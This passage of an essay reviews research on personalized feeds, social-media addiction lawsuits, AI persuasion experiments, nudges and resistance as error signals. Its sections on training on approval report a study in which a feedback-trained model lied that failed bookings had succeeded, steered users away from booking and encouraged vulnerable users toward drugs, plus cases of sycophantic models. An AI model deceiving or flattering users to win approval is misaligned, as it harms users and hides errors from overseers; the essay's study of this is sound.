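Researchers looked for such lasting effects in experiments around the 2020 US election. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) measured how the ranking on Facebook and Instagram affected users' dislike of the opposing political side, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect. Other researchers have also found no long-term effect of feed ranking on people's beliefs.

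These null results count against the view that a feed can easily remake its users' politics. They are weaker evidence that ranking does no harm, because changing one person's feed doesn't change anyone else's. If years of ranking have led people to write angrier posts, a chronological feed will contain those posts too. Ranking may also have influenced whom the person follows, and therefore whose posts appear in the chronological feed. An experiment on individual users cannot measure effects that have already reached both groups, so it cannot show whether such effects exist.

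Studies of YouTube have found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material. These findings make less certain the earlier popular view that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos.

A more targeted experiment did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents. For ten days, they reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers so that some saw more of these posts and others saw fewer. The reordering changed affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. Seeing more of these posts also immediately increased negative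 emotions such as sadness and anger.

The two findings are compatible. A chronological feed reorders all posts without targeting hostile ones, while Piccardi and colleagues specifically changed how hostile posts were ranked. The platforms also differed, and a change over ten days may not last. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a ranking's effects depend on what its designers choose to promote.

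Kleinberg and colleagues cite other experiments, in which people who stopped using social media altogether appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This fits their model, in which someone can use a service heavily and get little from it. But giving up social media also removes advertising, news and contact with friends, so these experiments don't show how much of the effect comes from personalized ranking.

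### Safety tools that are easy to dismiss

Companies have mostly responded to complaints about harm by adding controls around the feed. In 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which gave users under 18 default privacy protections, time limits and content restrictions. Parents could block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day.

*Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66 percent of Instagram's youth safety tools either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers also criticized how easily users could dismiss reminders about the time. Meta replied that the reminders were meant to leave the decision to the young person unless a parent had set a strict limit, and were working as intended.

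Sunstein defends AI advice on similar grounds, because people can ignore it if it is wrong. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, however, a reminder helps only if it gives system 2 time to act. A teenager who dismisses it with one tap may have thought about the advice and refused it, or she may have tapped as automatically as she scrolls, in which case her freedom to refuse did not protect her judgment.

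### The American lawsuits

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case to reach trial among thousands of American lawsuits over addictive design. Kaley, the 20-year-old plaintiff, had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers objected to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so jurors were told to disregard the content she had seen.

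Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties came from elsewhere, especially her home life. YouTube argued that it was a video service like television and that she had averaged only one minute a day on its short videos. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not the sole cause.

CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms and in failing to warn users. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Damages totaled $6 million, half of it punitive because jurors decided the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud." The jurors were not unanimous. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused to overturn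 the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The verdict concerns one woman, and the jury did not decide how often social media harms young people or whether personalized ranking was to blame. Endless scrolling and autoplay can be the same for every user, so the case is better evidence that companies can design a service to override people's intentions than it is for any claim about personalization.

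No other young person's case had produced a verdict on addictive design by early November. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that the plaintiff in the next test case settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the remaining claims against Meta. Two more teenagers settled with all four companies before opening statements. The first school district chosen for trial also settled, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). A company may settle because its defense is weak, but settling also saves legal costs and keeps its executives from testifying.

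Two large penalties in New Mexico concerned other matters. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state child exploitation laws, and in October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal the October penalty.

### A time limit for every teenager

The most extensive changes came from a settlement that Meta reached with most US states in August 2026, several days into another trial. Meta denied designing its services to be addictive. Under the terms in The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), it would pay about $11.7 billion over ten years, and up to $5 billion more if rival platforms signed comparable agreements. The settlement needed a judge's approval. For teenagers, it included:

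- a default block on Facebook and Instagram from midnight to 6 a.m.
- a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, not counting messaging and long videos.
- the option of a feed without algorithmic personalization.
- an independent auditor to monitor compliance for ten years.

Teenagers would need a parent's approval to change the block or the limit. They would have to choose the non-personalized feed themselves, and The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) says turning off autoplay would also be optional.

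The states responded to a highly personalized system largely with uniform rules. A sixteen-year-old who runs a page for her school's chess club gets the same two-hour limit as one who cannot stop scrolling. But everyone can see the limit, and a parent can change it, so it is easier to dispute than a ranking formula. It also works without the company knowing anything about a teenager's considered preferences.

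Its main weakness is that it limits how long teenagers watch without settling what Meta should recommend to them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in the trial, compared it to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day. He wanted Meta to address the recommendations, which he thinks leave teenagers craving more.

The terms would become stricter if competitors adopted equivalent ones, with a nightly block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and a limit of 60 minutes per app. Meta's chief legal officer argued in KMUW's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) that the plan would work only if all of Meta's competitors joined, because teenagers move easily between apps. This argument serves Meta's interests, but a company that gives up engagement on its own may well lose users to one that does not.

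### The European proceedings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission thought TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false."

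In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. Duffy reports that the Commission objected to autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and personalized recommendations, and that it considered Meta's time reminders too easy to dismiss. Meta disputed the finding, citing Teen Accounts.

The European Commission returned to TikTok on November 6, this time over its recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos she gets, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. Someone who watches such videos because she is unhappy may therefore get a feed full of them. The research on YouTube doesn't contradict this, since it concerned how people reached extreme political channels, not what happened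 to people with mental health problems.

All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can contest them before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it decides that a company did, it could fine that company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The researcher Cecilia Isola expects the process to take time and notes that appeals in earlier cases lasted a year or more (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

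### Whether a better target would be enough

A defender of personalized, beneficent AI can blame these problems on the systems' objective. Companies earned money from attention, so they built systems that captured it. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and made people happier. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their political opponents by changing which posts a feed promoted. If the objective matters this much, a system optimized for people's well-being should produce different results from one optimized for clicks.

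Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better aims are enough. The company in their model already wants its users to be happy, but it goes wrong because it can measure only their behavior. Any other measure would also be a stand-in for well-being. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

The law can sound more damning than it is. Suppose a company picks posts by a survey score that equals a post's true value plus a random error, and that both vary equally across posts, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring post turns out like this:

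| Posts to choose from | Survey score of the top post | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If the error in a measure is random, the company overestimates how good its chosen post is, and the overestimate grows as the company searches through more posts. But the user still gets a better post from the larger search, so the error does no harm.

Optimizing a measure does harm only when something raises the measure while lowering the real value, as content that leaves people wanting more does for session length. The disagreement is therefore about whether measures of well-being have a similar weakness, and they probably do. An assistant trained to get high satisfaction ratings could reassure a user who needed a warning, or ask for a rating just after a pleasant conversation. It might also lower the user's expectations, or change what the user wants to something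 easier to provide. None of the experiments on feeds show how serious this would be, because none trained a system for months to raise people's reported well-being.

A company could catch the problem more easily by checking its results against a measure the system was not trained to raise. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little additional information could help a platform learn which of its content is like chips and which is like salad. For instance, a company could train an assistant on daily ratings and have outside researchers ask a sample of users a year later whether they were glad they had used it. If the ratings rose while the later answers got worse, the company would know it had a problem, as long as it did not then train the assistant on those answers too.

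Someone would still have to choose what the outside researchers ask. Béjar's main complaint about the settlement was that it "allows Meta to define harm," although he praised its age-check rules for setting goals and requiring independent tests. Under those rules, for example, Meta may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. An auditor can check that figure far more easily than determine whether those teenagers are better off.

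## How strongly AI influences people, and what personalization adds

A conversational AI can write its own arguments, answer objections and adapt to the person it is talking to, whereas a social media feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. Critics expect the AI's influence to be harder to resist than an order, which could mean that people give in to it more often or that they are less likely to notice it.

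### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans each took part in a short online debate. They argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

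Participants who faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81 percent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who faced a human without the data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22 percent higher than with a human, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better with the data, though they had only minutes to use it.

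Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Author Correction* that GPT-4 was 49 percent more persuasive with personal data than without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3 to +128 percent, so the data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. The original article reported a significant difference because of a calculation error.

Participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified their opponent as an AI about three times in four. Across all the debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward their opponent's position than people who thought it was human. This doesn't prove that the belief made them easier to persuade, since they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good, but there is no sign that recognizing an AI made people harder to persuade.

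### Personal data compared with facts and training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models moved people an average of 9.4 points toward that position, compared with people who had no such conversation.

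The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments:

- They told the model what the participant already thought about the issue and why.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included such information, along with details such as age, education and party.
- They used a second program to pick, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one it predicted would most persuade that particular person.

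Together, these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change to the AI | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalizing its arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness (openly available models) | 2.32 |
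| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The AI was most persuasive when it made many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

### AI against expert persuaders

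*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human competition, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7 and the AI by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

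The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limit also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The AI also persuaded people to give small amounts of money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

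Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

| Experiment | Total effect | Part due to personalization | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 81% higher odds of agreement than with a human opponent | 49% higher odds, but possibly zero | Measured only right after the debate |
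| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 9.4 points | 0.43 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | About 13 points | Not measured separately | About 14% left after 5–10 months |

### Why the studies disagree about personalization

The studies disagree less than they appear to. The debate experiment was too small to measure the benefit of personal data precisely, and its corrected result is compatible with a small benefit like the one in the larger study. There is also less evidence than public worry might suggest. Among the studies it reviewed, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one that explicitly personalized the AI's messages.

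Message length may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left room for only a few arguments. Suppose there are twenty arguments for a policy and only one would persuade a particular woman. An AI that picks one at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it, so knowing about her could help a lot. If the AI makes fifteen of the arguments, the chance is already 75 percent without any information about her. This would explain why personal data added so little in long conversations full of facts, though neither team tested this directly.

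Even the "non-personalized" AI in these experiments could read what people wrote and respond to it. If a woman says she opposes a new tax because her shop is struggling, any competent model will talk about shops. The experiments therefore measured what a model gains from having personal data in advance, which is less than the full value of adapting to someone. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. That gain may come partly from adapting to the person and partly from having time to say more.

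Personalization can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Correctly personalized messages raised more than generic ones in only one study, while messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. If, for example, good tailoring added 2 points and bad tailoring subtracted 3, an AI would have to read people correctly more than 60 percent of the time for personalization to help on average.

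Finally, studies differ in whether they measure attitudes, intentions, trust or behavior. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's messages influenced people's attitudes and intentions when the messages matched the recipients' traits, such as personality or political orientation. But a message that people call persuasive does not always change their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust in it without consistently changing their donations.

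### Nudges and defaults

Critics such as Yeung worry more about surroundings that adjust to each person than about arguments. The evidence on nudges comes mostly from simpler versions, and their average effect is disputed. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, by Mertens and colleagues, put it at 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. But researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures, so an average of published results is likely to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed Mertens and colleagues' interpretation of the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

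Trials by government nudge units are useful evidence because researchers had access to the complete record, including failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 such trials covering 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of what they promoted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The 1.4-point effect is small for any one person, but it amounts to 14,000 more people in every million.

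Defaults have larger effects. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the effect at 0.58, with a wide confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Publication bias could also inflate these averages. Even so, a personal agent that books, buys or cancels things unless its user objects would turn many of the user's decisions into defaults, which may give it more influence than any argument it could make.

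Whether tailoring makes nudges stronger is much less clear. Personalized fuel-cost labels showed no clear advantage, and AI-written energy messages seemed to work best on people who already cared about the environment. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, similarly found that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

The review also reports that telling people about a nudge does not change how well it works. That counts against Yeung's suggestion that openness would weaken nudges, but it also means a notice would do little to help people resist them. Practice may help more. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* cites evidence that the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them, is weaker among experienced traders.

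None of these experiments compared persuasion or a nudge with a command. But orders backed by police moved millions of Tanzanians who had not moved when the government only encouraged them, while the best AI persuaders shifted opinions by about 13 points out of 100. So it seems unlikely that people give in to AI persuasion more often than to a command backed by enforcement. The claim that people notice AI persuasion less than a command has better support. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

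### Five days of advice

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations on subjects the researchers chose, whereas the worry about personalized AI is about years of guidance from an assistant that someone trusts.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a longer study, in which 992 participants discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had a memory of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

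All three groups came to see the AI as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, at about the same rate. They also became more willing to take its advice. Personalization did not change participants' confidence in their own abilities or make them accept more of the deliberately impossible suggestions the AI offered in a final test. Participants whose AI remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

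On the first day, people with a personalized AI were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary one (by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations). The researchers suggest that an AI that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the AI with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, and people were still less willing to take its advice. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions to personalize, which the ordinary AI did not have, may explain the difference.

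After five days, people who used the ordinary AI or the one with a memory said they had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. People whose AI had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of discussing relationships every day for a week. The results suggest that repeated contact matters more than personal data, at least at first.

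The effect of several years of conversations can't be estimated by simply multiplying these results. Suppose each conversation moves a woman's opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift survives each month, roughly as in the 2025 experiments. With one conversation a month, she would settle about 17 points from her original view right after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. With one a day, the same arithmetic gives a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. Repeated conversations must therefore add less and less, but experiments with one conversation cannot show how quickly the effect shrinks.

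The subject also matters, so the small benefit of personalization in political arguments is weak evidence about how much it adds to advice on someone's own life. An AI knows far more facts about tax policy than most of the people it talks to, and its advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among people who knew less). A woman deciding whether to leave her job knows more than the AI does about what she can afford and what she enjoys, so general facts may persuade her less and knowing her may help the AI more.

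### Good reasons and manipulation

If AI persuades people mostly through facts and arguments, that seems to favor the defenders of AI guidance. Changing someone's mind by telling her something relevant and true respects her judgment, because she can check the claim and weigh it herself. Manipulation works differently, for example by exploiting her fear or fatigue, so it could lead her to a bad choice as easily as a good one. A car seller gives a buyer a reason when he tells her what she would spend on fuel, but he manipulates her when he falsely claims that stock is running out.

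The experiments do not fall clearly on the good side of this line. The models gave people facts, but people were persuaded by the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. In the 2025 study, changes that made an AI more persuasive also tended to make it less truthful. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive versions overall, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

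Lying does not seem to be what made the models persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much influence. But users apparently cannot tell whether a developer has done this, so they have to rely mainly on the developer or on outside checks to protect them.

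An AI can also mislead people with true statements. For example, an assistant could give the car buyer a dozen accurate facts in favor of one car and never mention its expensive repairs. A lawyer in court does something similar, but the other side has a lawyer too. Someone who relies on one assistant may never hear the other side unless she asks. Long, fast messages may also leave her little time to think of objections. Slowing an AI down and shortening its answers removed its advantage over expert humans, so developers have a simple way to limit its influence if they want to.

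These results weaken the fear that an AI will find and exploit each person's secret weakness, but they do much less to answer the objection that it will push everyone the same way. If the same facts persuade nearly everyone, whoever controls a popular AI can influence a whole population without collecting any personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could skew public debate by deciding which positions their models will defend, even if everyone had equal access to the models. People would at least hear similar arguments, so they could compare what they heard and object together, which Koralus thought personalization would make difficult.

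If knowing a person adds little to an AI's power to persuade her, the case made by defenders of personalized AI is weaker too, because that knowledge may also add little to the AI's power to help her do what she finds hard. An assistant could know exactly why a smoker wants to quit and when she is most likely to give in, yet be hardly better at talking her out of a cigarette than one that knew nothing about her.

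## Resistance and refusal as signs of error

People who don't notice that an AI is influencing them have little reason to object, and objections are one of the main ways planners learn that a plan is wrong. Complaining, evading the rules and leaving can all alert a planner to a mistake. Tanzania's officials received many such signals and mostly ignored them. An AI whose influence suits people well might receive very few, even while it makes serious mistakes.

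### Evasion in a Malaysian village

Signs of error are often easy to miss. Scott spent two years in a rice-growing village he called Sedaka, in the Malaysian state of Kedah, according to Lahusen's essay on his work. The village's poorer residents seldom defied anyone openly and instead relied on what Scott calls everyday resistance, such as foot-dragging, evasion, false compliance and feigned ignorance.

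Scott, in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, describes how farmers in the villages he studied dealt with the zakat, an Islamic tithe of one tenth of the harvest. Until 1960 they gave it locally and voluntarily. Then the provincial authorities took it over and required farmers to register their land and yields. Farmers responded in four ways:

- Some never registered their fields.
- Some reported less land or a smaller crop than they had.
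- Some delivered less rice than even their false reports required.
- The rice they did deliver was of the poorest quality, often damp or mixed with straw and stones.

*Resistance without Protest and without Organization* (Scott, 1987) describes villagers who were required by law to give the government ten of every hundred sacks of rice they harvested. The government received fewer than two, and nobody rioted, marched or sent a petition. Only two villagers had been charged with nonpayment in two decades, and both belonged to the opposition party.

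The government could have learned from the farmers' reasons for resisting the tithe. Landlords who didn't farm, business owners and officials escaped it, and none of the rice came back to help the village's poor. Yet most villagers still gave rice privately to poor relatives, neighbors and religious teachers. An official who blamed the shortfall on greed would have been wrong, because the farmers objected to how the state ran the tithe, not to charity.

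A government can sometimes detect this kind of resistance in its totals. In Hungary, for example, 1.3 million acres of farmland had vanished from the records by 1954. Governments respond to such resistance differently. Scott argues that nearly two decades of hidden grain and underreported land helped force China's reforms of 1978, many of which legalized what farmers were already doing. Stalin responded to similar evasion around 1930 by collectivizing the farms completely, and later called the farmers' quiet resistance sabotage. Malaysia's ruling party tolerated the evasion because it needed the farmers' votes.

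### Exit, voice and silence

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organization serves them badly. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands. Voice means complaining or trying to change the organization from within. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it usually needs complaints to find out what. Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman thought that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks.

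Everyday resistance falls between leaving and complaining. The farmers couldn't easily leave and had little to gain from complaining, so they stayed and handed over bad rice.

A planner cannot assume that people who don't resist or complain are satisfied. In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott reports that the poor of Sedaka tried to stop the combine harvesters and failed. Afterwards they said, "It doesn't matter whether you protest or not, nothing comes of it." They also never brought up land reform, because no party or official had proposed it, but almost all were enthusiastic when Scott asked about it.

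Still, these villagers knew what they disliked. Evasion, exit and voice all require people to recognize that something is wrong.

### How errors can disappear from view

Suppose a plan is wrong for 200 of the 1,000 people it covers. If 60 percent of them notice and half of those do something about it, the planner sees 60 error signals. Now suppose that an AI presents the same plan so well that only 10 percent notice:

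| | Clumsy presentation | Well-fitted influence |
|---|---|---|
| People for whom the plan is wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Those who notice | 120 | 20 |
| Those who act on it | 60 | 10 |
| Measured error | 6% | 1% |
| Real error | 20% | 20% |

The planner would think that the plan had improved greatly, although it is still wrong for the same 200 people. The planner would also see about 10 signals if the plan had really improved, so that it was wrong for only 33 people, and 60 percent of them noticed. The planner cannot tell these cases apart by counting signals. The plan could even become wrong for 300 people, and if 10 percent of them noticed, the planner would see 15 signals and still believe that the plan had improved since the clumsy version.

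The nurse's veto over the savings transfer would fail in the same way if she didn't realize that the transfer would hurt her.

The 10 percent figure is invented, but one common way of training real systems might push them in that direction.

### Training on approval

Many AI products let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can use those ratings to train the system to give more of the kinds of answers that users rate well. But a user may approve of an answer because it is good or because she hasn't noticed what is wrong with it, and the training treats both ratings the same way.

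In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They started with a small language model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings until its scores stopped rising.

In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, since users who decided not to travel wouldn't complain about a missing ticket.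 For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, simulated users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2 percent of them gave encouragement good ratings. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than the original model.

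When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model produces an answer. Even so, a developer who read it would see good intentions, much as Nyerere saw progress in his officials' statistics.

No real people took part, and the researchers wrote gullibility into the vulnerable users' profiles, though they got similar results when the profiles didn't mention gullibility outright. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can hide errors, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

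### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to say what pleases users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

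The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

OpenAI's routine tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users then complained that the model had become too fawning. By April 27, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

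This case supports both sides. Approval ratings were misleading, as the critics would expect. But users complained and the company reversed itself within days, while Tanzania's campaign went on for years. The complaints may have come so quickly because the flattery was crude. A milder version might have pleased people just as much and attracted less attention.

### Advice that people prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one test, described in an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer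 was not at fault in 51 percent of the posts.

In one experiment on how sycophantic answers affect people, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some used a version set up to be sycophantic, and others used one set up not to be. On seven-point scales, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did and were 0.49 points less willing to try to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

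The experiment did not include a group that talked to no AI, so some of the difference may come from the other version persuading people that they were wrong, which would not always be an improvement. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. "Dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return after one conversation, which does not prove that anyone came to depend on the AI.

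These findings show another way errors can go unreported. If a woman quarrels with her sister and an AI wrongly assures her that she was right, much of the harm falls on the sister, who never gets an apology. Only the woman can rate the conversation, and she may give the AI a thumbs-up.

### How users rated harmful conversations

The best evidence from everyday use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower a user in one of three ways:

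- giving her false beliefs about reality.
- replacing her moral judgments with the AI's.
- leading her to act against her own values, for instance by sending a message to her partner that the AI wrote.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software development.

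Most of these conversations carried only a risk of harm, but the researchers found signs of actual harm in a smaller number. About 0.048 percent showed users adopting false beliefs, in some cases conspiracy theories that led them to end relationships or confront people. Another 0.018 percent showed users regretting something they had done, often sending a message the AI had drafted, with some saying "It wasn't me."

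To see how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had acted against her values | Much lower |
| User had made a moral judgment against her values | Much lower |

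This is close to the invented example. People lowered their ratings when they realized that the AI had led them astray, so the developer received an error signal. But people who adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, and the developer received praise.

The contrast is partly a product of the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed users who realized their mistake later. And people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But risky conversations received above-average ratings, which is unlikely if users generally recognized and disliked these exchanges.

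Training doesn't have to follow raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among answers to 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did little to reduce such replies, but it didn't increase them much either, so a developer can probably avoid making the problem worse.

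### When users fight back

People often resist algorithms. In *Interview with James C. Scott*, the interviewer summarizes Scott's view that the form of resistance depends on the form of power. Users of algorithms have found new forms. Uber drivers near Washington have switched off the app together to create an apparent shortage and raise fares. The Danish clinicians whose AI system didn't suit their work devised workarounds, and the students in Brooklyn walked out over Summit Learning. Other people stop using a service.

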